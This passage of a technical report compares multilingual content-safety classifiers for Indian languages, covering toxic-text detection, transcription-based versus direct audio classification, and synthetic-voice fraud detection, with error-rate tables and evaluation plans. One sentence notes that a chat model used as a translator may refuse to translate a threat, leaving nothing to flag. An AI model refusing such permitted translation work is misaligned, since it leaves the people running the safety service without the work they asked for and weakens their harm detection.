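| Punjabi | 43.8 | 81.2 | 19% | 20% |
| Gujarati | 63.6 | 99.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Tamil | 19.2 | 78.6 | 26% | 14% |

The Telugu and Urdu models have almost the same F1, but the Urdu model flags about six times as many harmless messages, while the Telugu model misses more than twice as many toxic ones. Different thresholds might explain much of this difference. Even the Marathi model would wrongly block about 860 of 10,000 harmless messages, which is too many for a health service.

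The gains from fine-tuning are probably smaller than they look. To get the scores before fine-tuning, Beniwal and colleagues gave the model only the message and took whatever it generated as the label. Asking it to judge whether the message was toxic would have been a fairer baseline. The near-perfect Gujarati result may reflect how they built the dataset. They found some of the text by searching for keywords and automatically labelled messages as toxic if they contained certain words, so a model could do well by learning those words.

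LionGuard 2 provides better evidence, because Tan and colleagues varied the training data while keeping the design the same. It uses a general-purpose text model from OpenAI to convert each message into numbers, so only a small classifier needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Its average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. The final version used 26,207 texts, about 3% of the number in UnityAI-Guard.

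Those local comments helped with Singlish far more than with Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. On one benchmark, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil. OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0 in Singlish and 7.4 in Tamil, so it missed nearly all harmful Tamil messages. Two general systems, Google's Model Armor and Meta's Llama Guard 4, beat LionGuard 2 in Tamil with scores of about 73.

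Tan and colleagues tried to fix this by translating their Singlish data into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o mini. Adding the translations to the Singlish data lowered the F1 on that Tamil benchmark from 50.9 to 23.1, and scores also fell on two other Tamil tests. Tan and colleagues suspect the translations lost much of the toxicity. IndicGuard did well after training on translated Tamil, but its test messages came from the same translation process, so its results do not contradict this.

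### Classify directly, translate first or train a local model

The health service could run an existing classifier on the original message, translate the message into English and classify the translation, or train a classifier on local data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared these three approaches to detecting toxicity in 17 languages. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for the best system of each type in some of these languages. "Trained locally" means that the classifier was trained on data from the same dataset as the test.

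| Language | Existing classifier | Translated into English | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |

Translating text before classifying it beat existing classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It did about as well as training in the local language in most of the seven languages where the two could be compared, and was clearly worse only in Russian. Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it could widen the gap between those languages and the rest.

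The Indian results can't support either option. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu account for four of the 13 wins for translation, but every AUC in the five Indian languages is below 0.5, worse than guessing. All five test sets come from one dataset, and a likely explanation is that somebody read its labels backwards. If so, the "best" system in the table would be the worst, because the study picked whichever had the highest AUC. The selected systems fit this explanation, since GPT-4o was the best translator for most of the other languages, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B ranked first for all five Indian ones.

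Translation also adds ways to fail. A chat model that avoids harmful content may refuse to translate a threat, and the refusal contains nothing for the classifier to flag. *Translate, then Detect* reduced refusals in every language by fine-tuning the translator, but this did not improve detection in languages with less data. The translator must also be good at the language involved. Kumar and colleagues tried TowerInstruct, which does well in several European languages, on 1,725 English prompts. GPT-4o rated 1,691 of its Hindi translations bad, while another system, NLLB, got 1,470 entirely right. A translator would also have to handle romanised Marathi, and a spoken question would need transcription first.

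An existing classifier is the cheapest option and needs no training data, but the results for romanised Bangla suggest it is risky for users who type in Latin letters. For informal and mixed text, the strongest evidence supports local training, as in BanglaShield and LionGuard 2, provided that the training data includes the forms people use and enough ordinary harmless messages. *Translate, then Detect* compares the three options only by AUC, so it doesn't show how many harmless messages a service would block if it translated them first.

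None of these studies tested romanised Marathi, so the service would have to compare the three options on its own messages. It could ask users for permission to include their questions, and have several Marathi speakers label each one. With two thousand harmless questions, it could measure a false positive rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Harmful messages will be rare in such a sample, so local speakers would need to write additional ones in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English. The service could then set the thresholds so that all three options block the same share of harmless questions, and compare how many harmful messages each option misses in each form.

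## Classifying harmful speech from audio

Suppose the woman in Pune sends her question about the eighth month of pregnancy as a voice message. The health service could transcribe it and run a text safety classifier on the transcript, or run a classifier on the audio itself. Transcription might help her, because a speech recogniser can write spoken Marathi in Devanagari, while she types it in Latin letters. Two of the three guard models tested on Bangla missed far more harmful messages in Latin letters than in native script.

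For Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, the limited evidence favours transcribing speech and classifying the text over classifying the audio directly. The lowest speech recognition error rates in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi are nearly four times the lowest in Hindi, but there seems to be no published test showing that direct audio classification works better for those two languages.

### Where errors enter each design

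A service that transcribes first takes five steps:

1. It cuts the recording into stretches of speech. A short or quiet message may disappear here.
2. It identifies the language, unless the user has already chosen one. An accent can cause a mistake, and the recogniser may then write the wrong words or use the wrong script.
3. It converts the sounds into words. The recogniser looks for words that fit both the sounds and the patterns in its training data, so it may replace a dialect word or a rare insult with a common word that sounds similar.
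4. It scores the transcript with a text classifier, which has its own language gaps.
5. It blocks the message if the score is above the threshold.

The direct design replaces steps 2 to 4 with an audio encoder and a classifier. Language can cause errors in both parts. The encoder may have been pretrained on little Marathi speech, and the classifier may have been trained on harmful recordings in only a few languages. An unfamiliar accent can also change the encoder's output, just as it can change a transcript.

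*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) argues for classifying audio directly because a transcript leaves out hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. But transcribing the speech first gives human reviewers a text to check. It also lets testers separate the causes of a gap between languages or accents. They can run the text classifier on human transcripts and then on the speech recogniser's output, and any extra errors in the second run come from the recogniser.

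### Transcription errors by language

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for speech recognition on unscripted phone conversations, with 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. The team grouped districts into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. Josh Talks, an Indian media platform, built the benchmark with AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

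exchange4media's *Is India’s language challenge exposing the next big gap in AI advertising?* (March 2026) gave error rates of about 5% to 6% for Hindi and Bengali, 15% to 20% for Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, and 20% to 30% for Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. Newer results are better. The table compares word error rates, in percent, from Bhogale and colleagues (April 2026) and Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (August 2026). Both sets of figures allow for alternative spellings.

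| Language | Best recogniser, April | Best recogniser, August | IndicConformer, April | IndicConformer, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 5.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 9.0 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| Telugu | 18.2 | 11.4 | 23.7 | 19.8 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 11.5 | 26.0 | 20.9 |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
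| Chhattisgarhi | 17.2 | 13.4 | 31.6 | 24.4 |

*Indic-Transcribe-core*, which transcribes 25 languages in their native scripts, had the best August scores except in Chhattisgarhi, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better.

Some of the improvement may come from changes to the benchmark. The error rates of IndicConformer, an open-source recogniser, fell by 15% to 26% in relative terms between April and August. If its developers did not change it, the reference transcripts or accepted spellings must have changed, which would also have reduced the lowest error rates on the benchmark. The lowest error rates fell by 22% to 39%, so newer recognisers probably account for the rest of that drop.

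The choice of recogniser can affect error rates more than the language does. In August, Microsoft's recogniser had an error rate of 7.5% in Hindi and 29.3% in Marathi. A service that picked it for its Hindi results would get five times as many errors in Marathi as with the best recogniser.

The benchmark leaves out many smaller languages, but *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of recognisers on IndicVoices, a collection in all 22 of India's scheduled languages. Over 11 of the less-resourced languages, including Santali and Manipuri, the average error rate was 17.7% for IndicConformer and 35.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

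### Accents, regions and short messages

Error rates in Voice of India, averaged over four recognisers, range from about 4% for Hindi in Nainital to 44% for Malayalam in Mannarakkat. Much of that range reflects the difference between the two languages, so it does not measure the effect of accent.

Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) compares Scribe v2's error rates on Hindi speech from 238 districts. The rates ranged from 2.4% to 12.1%, but some districts had only 20 clips, so chance probably widens the range. In Sonipat, where many people speak Haryanvi, the rate was 9.4% on 133 clips, while no other recogniser in the comparison exceeded 6.8%. This suggests Scribe v2 has particular trouble with speech from that district. For Haryana as a whole, though, its rate was 6.1%, barely above its 5.9% for all Hindi speech.

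Error rates may be much higher for migrants. Bhogale and colleagues report rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. The benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers in total, so this result may rest on a few people, but it is still a reason not to infer a caller's language from their location.

Short clips are also harder to transcribe. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than two, and a spoken threat or insult can easily last less than two seconds. The benchmark's conversations are about topics such as travel, education and health, so these figures don't measure how often recognisers miss slurs or threats.

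### Why word error rate overstates errors in mixed speech

The usual word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words that the recogniser replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a human transcript. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

This formula counts every difference in spelling as an error. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives the example of a five-word Hindi sentence meaning "he went to the doctor", in which the human transcriber wrote *doctor* in Latin letters. If the recogniser writes the word as डॉक्टर, the WER is 20%, even though it recognised every word correctly. Code-mixed speech is especially prone to this problem because it contains many English words that people write in either script.

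Voice of India uses the orthographically informed word error rate (OI-WER) instead. For each word or phrase, the benchmark stores a set of acceptable spellings, such as *doctor* and डॉक्टर. An algorithm finds the alignment with the fewest errors, counting any spelling in the set as correct. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, proposed many of the spellings, so the sets may include some that a careful human reader would reject.

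Averaged over the recognisers that Bhogale and colleagues tested on IndicVoices, OI-WER was lower than ordinary WER by 5.3 points in Marathi, 5.8 in Hindi, 13.9 in Malayalam and 14.4 in Tamil. They attribute the difference in Hindi to its many borrowed words. In Malayalam, writers can also split or join many words, so ordinary WER overstates the gap between Hindi and Malayalam.

Speech recognisers also make some real errors on English words in Indian speech. Josh Talks checked 184,113 of these words, accepting alternative spellings, and found that Microsoft's recogniser got 29% wrong. Most of the others got between 10% and 14% wrong.

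A low OI-WER does not guarantee that a text classifier will work on the transcript. OI-WER counts an insult as correct in either script, but the classifier's training data may have included it in only one. In Urdu, Scribe v2 transcribed 7% of the clips in Devanagari, and converting them to Urdu script removed 7.6 points of error. The recogniser had transcribed most of that speech correctly, but a classifier trained only on Urdu script would still have had trouble with the transcripts. The service should therefore test its classifier on the exact output of its recogniser.

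### What a lost word costs

Suppose a text classifier catches a share r of harmful messages when it has perfect transcripts, and each of those messages contains one word that gives it away. If the recogniser loses that word with probability p, the share caught is

r × (1 − p)

With r = 85%, the classifier catches 81% of harmful messages if the recogniser loses the word 5% of the time, and 64% if it loses the word 25% of the time. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the recogniser's errors would make the classifier miss about 43 more in the first case and 213 more in the second.

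The calculation assumes that the classifier always misses a message without its key word, that other transcription errors have no effect, and that the recogniser is equally likely to lose the word whether the message is easy or hard to classify. These assumptions are often false for real messages. The table shows the result if a message has two important words and the recogniser loses each independently.

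| What the classifier needs | Each word lost 5% of the time | Each word lost 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One key word | 81% caught | 64% caught |
| Either of two words | 85% caught | 80% caught |
| Both words | 77% caught | 48% caught |

A classifier may therefore still detect a long abusive rant from a poor transcript but miss a veiled threat that depends on several words. Transcription errors may also occur together, since a noisy line can garble the whole message. In that case, a second harmful word does little to help detection.

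OI-WER is only a rough substitute for p because it counts words the recogniser adds, which do not remove the key word, and gives common words the same weight as rare insults. If p equalled the August error rate for Marathi, a classifier that caught 85% of harmful speech from perfect transcripts would catch 80% with the best recogniser and 60% with Microsoft's.

Transcription can also make harmless speech look harmful, for example by dropping the *not* from "I will not hurt you." Josh Talks found that Microsoft's recogniser dropped 6% of negations and replaced another 11%. Sarvam Audio, an Indian recogniser, dropped 1% and replaced 4%. The formula above leaves out these false positives, so the service would have to measure them separately.

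### AudioGuard's results by language

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines the two designs. Whisper transcribes the speech, and TextGuard, a classifier based on Google's Gemma 3, scores the transcript. At the same time, a second classifier examines the audio for children's voices, the voices of public figures, and sounds such as gunfire. Rules then combine the scores. For example, the system can block a recording if the scores for sexual content and a child's voice are both above their thresholds.

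Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard only on English. To test it in 17 languages, they translated 1,350 English examples with Google Translate and generated speech from the translations. The table gives F1 scores for some of the languages.

| Language | Gemma before training | TextGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 |
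| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Japanese | 0.428 | 0.573 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |

Hindi, the only Indian language in the test, had the lowest score of the 17 languages. Kang and colleagues emphasise that training on English raised scores in every language. But it raised the English score most, so the gap between English and Hindi grew from 24 points to 30.

These scores do not show how much of the gap comes from Whisper and how much from TextGuard. Running TextGuard on the original Hindi text would help separate the two sources of error. A text classifier trained on Hindi might close much of the gap, since IndicGuard scored almost as well on typed Hindi as on typed English. Because the parts of AudioGuard are separate, a developer could replace TextGuard without retraining the rest. The Hindi speech was synthetic and translated, so real callers with regional accents could be harder to transcribe.

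Training on imperfect transcripts helps. Kang and colleagues converted training text to speech and back, which introduced realistic recognition errors. On one speech test, this raised TextGuard's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%, removing about a third of its errors.

They also compared AudioGuard with audio language models that judge recordings directly. AudioGuard's average accuracy was 87%, against 74% for Gemini 3. To count as correct, a system had to identify risks in the voice or background as well as in the words, including which public figure was speaking. On the words alone, TextGuard and Gemini 3 were almost equal in the main speech test, at 93.6% and 93.4%. AudioGuard's advantage in that test came from its separate audio classifier, so it is not evidence that transcription is better for judging what people say.

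### The same recordings with and without transcription

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison. Its dataset has 20,000 labelled clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Annotators marked profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and bullying. They could also mark a clip as toxic for an aggressive tone or a veiled threat.

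One study used SONAR, a set of encoders that map speech and text with similar meanings to similar vectors across many languages, so it could run the same small classifier on audio and on Whisper transcripts. When trained only on English and Spanish, the classifier did about equally well on average with audio and transcripts in the other languages. When trained on all the languages, it did better with transcripts. In English, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63 from audio and 0.75 from transcripts.

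The selection of clips may favour classifiers that use transcripts. Clips were selected by searching transcripts and translations with text classifiers and word lists to find enough toxic speech, which would tend to miss clips whose harm lies in the tone. On the other hand, the version of Whisper used was from 2022, and a newer recogniser could widen the advantage of transcription. Some languages had only a few dozen toxic clips in the test set, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one language.

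Both versions of the direct model from Zhu and colleagues also scored poorly on MuTox, with F1 scores of 42 and 45 out of 100, even though MuTox was part of their training data. They scored 100 on spoken prompts from AdvBench, but AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything would get the same score. Zhu and colleagues did not test a transcript classifier on these recordings, so their results do not show whether using the audio directly helped.

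### Hate speech in synthetic audio

Two studies from Interspeech 2025, a speech technology conference, cover more Indian languages. They examine whether a classifier can recognise hate speech in synthetic voices, which is a separate task from detecting that a voice is synthetic.

*SynHate* (Ranjan, Pipariya et al., 2025) presents a dataset in 37 languages, built from MuTox and ADIMA, a collection of recordings labelled for profanity in ten Indian languages. Classifiers must sort each clip into one of four classes: real and normal, real and hateful, fake and normal, or fake and hateful. The study tested five audio models, including two sizes of Whisper and the self-supervised models XLS-R and mHuBERT. Whisper-small did best overall. Results varied notably by language, and models trained on one dataset did not transfer well to another.

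The four classes make SynHate harder to use for choosing a safety classifier, because a model that correctly recognises hate speech but mistakes a real voice for a fake one still puts the clip in the wrong class. The source labels also differ, since MuTox covers several kinds of toxicity and ADIMA covers profanity. These differences, rather than language, could explain some of the difficulty in moving between datasets.

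The other study, *Multimodal Zero-Shot Framework for Deepfake Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* by Ranjan, Ayinala and colleagues, collected 127,290 texts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu and generated speech from them. Its model takes the text and the audio. Training moves examples with the same label closer together, whatever their language, and a classifier then labels each text-audio pair as hateful or not. The study divided the languages into two groups and compared its model with three text-only models. The table gives the accuracies.

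| Training languages | Test languages | Best text-only model | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, Bengali, Tamil | The same | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| English, Hindi, Telugu | The same | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Marathi, Bengali, Tamil | English, Hindi, Telugu | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| English, Hindi, Telugu | Marathi, Bengali, Tamil | 74.6% | 78.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that audio improves detection. But a speech generator made the audio from the same text, so the audio probably contained no hostile tone for the model to use. The new model also differs from the text-only models in its text encoder and training method. In the first row, three simpler models that combined text and audio had accuracies between 76.2% and 79.0%, so adding audio did not consistently help.

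The text-only models used the original text, which had no recognition errors, and no model used audio alone, so the study does not compare the service's two options. It also does not give separate results for Hindi or Marathi. The weaker results for English, Hindi and Telugu may be partly due to the data, since only about 1% of the Telugu texts seem to be hateful.

### Which design to use for which languages

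For Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, the best recognisers now have error rates below 6%. Transcribing first is the better starting point for these languages if the text classifier works well in the script the recogniser produces. The MuTox comparison supports this choice, though its results come mainly from other languages.

Transcription is also a reasonable default for Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Kannada, where the best recognisers have error rates between 7% and 12%. For these languages, the text classifier should train on imperfect transcripts. A service that has to use a weaker recogniser should first check how many harmful messages it misses.

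The case is weaker for Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Maithili, where even the best recognisers get between 11% and 14% of words wrong, and weaker still for Santali and Manipuri. A direct classifier might do better in these languages, but it would need harmful recordings to learn from, and MuTox has none in any of them. For these languages, the service could run both designs and send a message to a human reviewer when the two designs disagree.

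In any language, a service that needs to catch hostile tone, screams or gunshots should keep transcription and add an audio classifier, as AudioGuard does.

The health service could choose between the two designs for its own users by comparing them on voice messages in the same way as the three options for text, breaking down the results by language and region. Volunteers could record the additional harmful messages, but they may sound less hostile reading threats aloud than people who mean them, so the test could underestimate how much a direct classifier gains from tone.

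## Reducing the gap

The easiest way to reduce a language gap is to set a separate threshold for each language. This requires no training, but it cannot improve a detector's ability to separate real speech from synthetic speech. New training data or a different model can improve that ability, but either takes more work.

### A threshold for each language

In the constructed example, the bank set its threshold at 2 using language A, and the detector flagged 15.9% of real calls in B. Raising the threshold to 3 for B lowers that rate to 2.3% but raises the share of missed clones from 0.1% to 2.3%. In C, lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the share of missed clones from 15.9% to 2.3% and raises the share of real calls flagged from 0.1% to 2.3%.

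The bank can control false alarms using only bona fide speech. It can score a sample of real Marathi calls and set the threshold at the score that 2.3% of them exceed. With one clip from each of 1,000 callers, the true false positive rate should be within about 0.9 percentage points of that target. If clones are as rare as 10 in 100,000 calls, the bank need not check that the sampled calls are real. But it needs labelled synthetic Marathi clips to measure how many clones the new threshold misses. Borodin and colleagues used one threshold for all 66 languages because separate ones would have required labelled speech in each.

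Some methods try to adjust the scores without labels. Zhou and Wang tested one that treats the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of the recordings as examples of the two classes. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of the clips are real, it cut the share of real clips rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. But on a test set that was 96% synthetic, it accepted every synthetic clip. Nearly all the bank's calls are real, so this method would treat about a quarter of them as examples of synthetic speech.

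Separate thresholds can also make detectors miss more fakes. In one test by Fursule and colleagues, with detectors trained mostly on women's voices, separate thresholds for women and men lowered the false positive rate for men from 3.7% to 1.2%, the same as for women. But the share of synthetic male clips caught also fell, from 97% to 85%. The paper reports a fall for women too, from 99% to 92%, although their false positive rate did not change. A new threshold should not normally have that effect, so it is uncertain exactly how many more fakes were missed because of the separate thresholds.

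### Knowing which language the caller speaks

A threshold for Marathi is useful only if the bank knows the caller is speaking Marathi. Sharma and colleagues ran a public language identification network on 8,000 real clips in each language and on 8,000 synthetic clips from each generator. The table gives the share of clips whose language the network identified correctly.

| Language | Real speech | XTTS-v2 | FreeVC24 |
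|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| Gujarati | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Tamil | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Malayalam | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Marathi | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Hindi | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| Bengali | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kannada | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Punjabi | 78% | 67% | 66% |
| Sanskrit | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Urdu | 40% | 34% | 34% |

The network does not cover Odia. Its errors on Urdu probably include many clips labelled as Hindi, since the two are very similar in speech. If both need about the same threshold, the bank could treat them as one language.

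Mistakes in identification bring back some of the original gap. Suppose the network identifies a share a of the callers in language B correctly, and the rest get A's threshold of 2. B's false positive rate is then

a × 2.3% + (1 − a) × 15.9%

This gives 2.5% if the network is as accurate as it is for Telugu, 5.2% if it is as accurate as for Punjabi, and 10.4% if it is as accurate as for Urdu. Errors could also help a fraudster. If the network labels a clone speaking A as B, the threshold is 3 instead of 2, and the clone's chance of getting through rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. Choosing B in a phone menu could have the same effect, so it is safer to set the threshold using the language recorded in the customer's account.

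Code-mixing makes the problem worse, because a single language label does not fit a sentence such as "Majha account block jhala aahe". The network might label one such sentence as Marathi and the next as English. If the threshold were 3 for Marathi and 2 for English, a score of 2.5 would pass under the first label and be flagged under the second. The bank could instead set one threshold for all customers registered as Marathi speakers, using their real calls in Marathi, English and mixtures of the two. It should still measure the false positive rate for mixed calls separately, since the overall rate could be low even if the rate for mixed calls is high.

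Written messages are simpler in that software can tell Devanagari from Latin letters without error, so the health service could easily set a threshold for each script. But a lower threshold for romanised messages would also block more harmless ones, and the results for Bangla suggest that training a local classifier on every written form would work better.

### Training on more generators

The choice of generators for the training data can greatly affect detection, even if the number of clips stays the same. Rai and colleagues tested this with the detector described earlier, a small network on top of Whisper's unchanged encoder. They made synthetic speech in up to nine Indian languages with four text-to-speech systems (IndicF5, Indic VITS, OmniVoice and Meta's M4). Each training set had about 800 synthetic clips and 800 real clips from IndicVoices, apparently for each language.

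They then tested the detector on IndicSynth clips from XTTS-v2 and FreeVC24, which were absent from training, and on other real clips from IndicVoices.

| Generators in the training data | Synthetic clips from each | Unseen generators' clips detected | Real clips passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicF5 | 800 | 7.6% | 99.4% |
| M4 | 800 | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| Indic VITS | 800 | 10.7% | 100% |
| OmniVoice | 800 | 28.6% | 99.4% |
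| Indic VITS, M4 | 400 | 22.5% | 99.8% |
| IndicF5, Indic VITS | 400 | 25.6% | 99.6% |
| OmniVoice, IndicF5 | 400 | 30.4% | 98.9% |
| OmniVoice, M4 | 400 | 32.7% | 99.2% |
| OmniVoice, Indic VITS | 400 | 49.1% | 99.4% |
| IndicF5, OmniVoice, Indic VITS | 267 | 43.1% | 99.4% |
| OmniVoice, Indic VITS, M4 | 267 | 46.4% | 99.4% |
| All four | 200 | 51.1% | 99.1% |

Detection averaged 14% with one generator, 32% with two and 45% with three, and reached 51% with four, while the detector still passed about 99% of real clips. The worst single generator gave 8%.

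Two well-chosen generators did almost as well as four. The best pair, OmniVoice and Indic VITS, reached 49%, more than either set of three. They may complement each other because the four generators seem to form two groups, IndicF5 with OmniVoice and Indic VITS with M4, and the pair has one from each. In the same experiment, a detector trained on IndicF5 alone caught 81% of OmniVoice clips. One trained on Indic VITS alone caught 58% of M4 clips but less than 1% of the clips from IndicF5 or OmniVoice.

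Rai and colleagues looked for an explanation in Whisper's features. For each generator, they averaged each of the 768 numbers across all its clips, then measured the straight-line distance between the generators' averages.

| Training generator | Distance to XTTS-v2 | Distance to FreeVC24 | Distance to real speech | Unseen clips detected when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 1.27 | 1.92 | 2.60 | 28.6% |
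| IndicF5 | 2.15 | 2.33 | 1.12 | 7.6% |
| Indic VITS | 2.68 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 10.7% |
| M4 | 2.97 | 3.41 | 4.07 | 8.9% |

They conclude that a training generator helps if it is close to the unseen generators, and that its distance from real speech does not predict whether it helps. OmniVoice supports this because it is the closest to the unseen generators and the most useful, but IndicF5 is the second closest and the least useful. IndicF5 is also very close to real speech, so the detector may have learned a fine distinction between the two that misclassifies other generators' speech as real. Four generators are too few to settle the question.

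Even the best mix missed 49% of the unseen clips. Rai and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test generators that no mix of these four could cover. Part of the reason may be that FreeVC24 converts real speech into another voice, while all four training generators start from text. A detector that caught every XTTS-v2 clip and no FreeVC24 clip would miss about half the clips, but they report only the combined result. A lower threshold might catch more fakes but also flag more real speech. The 1% false positive rate was measured on speech from the same collection as the training speech, so it could be higher on the bank's phone lines.

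Training on a mix of generators is safer than training on one, since the bank does not know which generator a fraudster will use. In *SPADE*, Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the edited parts of English recordings, leaving out one of five generators at a time for testing. Models trained on the other four had an average equal error rate (EER) of 22.7% on the generator left out. Training on a single generator gave an average EER of 36.7%, although the best single generator gave 20.6%, lower than the mix.

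### Adding languages to the training data

Training on more languages can improve detection in a language that the training data doesn't include. Tseng and colleagues tested this on Japanese, using XTTS-v2 for all the edits. Models trained on Chinese, Dutch, German, Polish or Russian alone had EERs between 12% and 29%, while a model trained on all five had an EER of 8.9%. A model trained on five languages that transferred better, including English and Korean, had an EER of 2.1%, compared with 3.9% for the best model trained on only one of them.

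Training on speech in the target language is more dependable. Marek says even a small amount can make a decisive difference. Fine-tuning helped greatly in the *SEA-Spoof* and SATYAM experiments, though mostly on material similar to the training data. *ML-ITW* (2026), a benchmark of social media clips in 14 languages, found that better training data improved detection substantially but did not close the gap in realistic conditions.

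The bank could also make the problem worse by adding only the data that is easiest to get. It has plenty of real Marathi calls, while most public collections of synthetic speech are in other languages. *XMAD-Bench* warns that a detector can develop a language bias if its real and synthetic training clips cover different languages. The bank's detector might learn to treat Marathi as a sign that speech is real, which would reduce false alarms but let Marathi clones through. Matched pairs avoid this because each language has as many synthetic clips as real ones.

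### Changing the model

An encoder pretrained on many languages is a good starting point, though more languages are not always better. *Heterogeneity over Homogeneity* (Chetia Phukan, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pretrained models. On ASVspoof 2019, a small network had EERs of 1% to 2% with features from the three multilingual models and 9% to 10% with features from the English-only ones. But some of the multilingual models were about three times as large or more, which could explain part of the difference.

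In *Is Broader Better?*, Hurt and O'Donnell (2026) compared four encoders of equal size, about 315 million parameters each. They trained the rest of the detector on ASVspoof 2019 and averaged results over three training runs.

| Encoder | Languages in pretraining | EER on In-the-Wild | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 | 46.8% | 41.9% |
| XLSR-53 | 53 | 39.0% | 25.4% |
| XLS-R | 128 | 18.3% | 21.2% |
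| MMS | 1,406 | 22.7% | 24.4% |

XLS-R did best on both tests, though its EER on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 15% to 33% across training runs. The encoders also trained on different amounts of speech, from about 50,000 to 500,000 hours, so the number of languages may not be why their results differ.

Both tests are in English, where MMS's coverage of many smaller languages helps little. The ranking could be different for Indian speech. Kim and colleagues experimented with Hindi, Tamil and four Southeast Asian languages, and their detectors trained on one language had an average EER of 10.1% with MMS and 11.6% with XLS-R, so the bank should try both.

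Multilingual pretraining does not prevent a detector from doing poorly in other languages after it is fine-tuned on only one. On *HQ-MPSD* (2025), a benchmark of partly synthetic recordings, a detector built on a 128-language encoder and fine-tuned only on English did poorly in seven other languages. By contrast, the XLS-R detector that Huang and colleagues trained on English and Chinese had an EER of 1% on Hindi speech from generators it had seen in training.

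Language orthogonalization, which subtracts language information from the features, is easy to add because the encoder stays unchanged. It helps most when the training languages are similar. With training data from one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language, it lowered XLS-R's EER only from 3.0% to 2.9%, so it is mainly useful when the bank cannot get more varied speech.

### One detector or one for each language

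A single detector for all languages needs no language identification to choose a model, can score code-mixed calls directly, and gives some protection in languages with no training data. In the strongest direct comparison, by Tseng and colleagues, a model trained on 12 languages had an average EER of 0.33%, against 0.44% for 12 single-language models, each tested on its own language. The shared model was better in nine languages and slightly worse in Chinese, German and Japanese. But none of the languages was Indian, and all the edits came from one familiar generator. With background noise or echo, the shared model did somewhat worse than the English-only model.

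*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports good results without such broad training. The detector was trained on English and Chinese and had EERs of 3.9% to 5.7% in Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean. These figures are encouraging for a universal detector, but they are little evidence of how well it would work in Marathi.

The case for separate detectors is strongest when improving detection in one language worsens it in another. Fine-tuning MoLEx on *SEA-Spoof*, for instance, almost eliminated its errors in Hindi but increased them in English. A bank could avoid the added English errors by keeping the original model for English calls and using the new one for Hindi. It would then need to identify the language of each call, and a misidentified or code-mixed call could go to the wrong model. It would also have to retrain and test both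 models when new generators appeared.

A shared detector trained on several Indian languages, with separate thresholds where necessary, looks like the better choice for most Indian deployments. A separate model makes sense if it clearly beats the shared one on new speakers and generators, and if the bank reliably knows the caller's language.

### An order of work for a small budget

A team with little money should start with tests that show which remedy it needs.

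1. Score real calls from about 1,000 people in each main language at the current threshold. Include code-mixed calls, and English calls from Indian speakers.
2. Clone some of those voices, with consent, using at least one commercial generator, one open-source text-to-speech system and one voice conversion system. Send the clones over the bank's own phone line.
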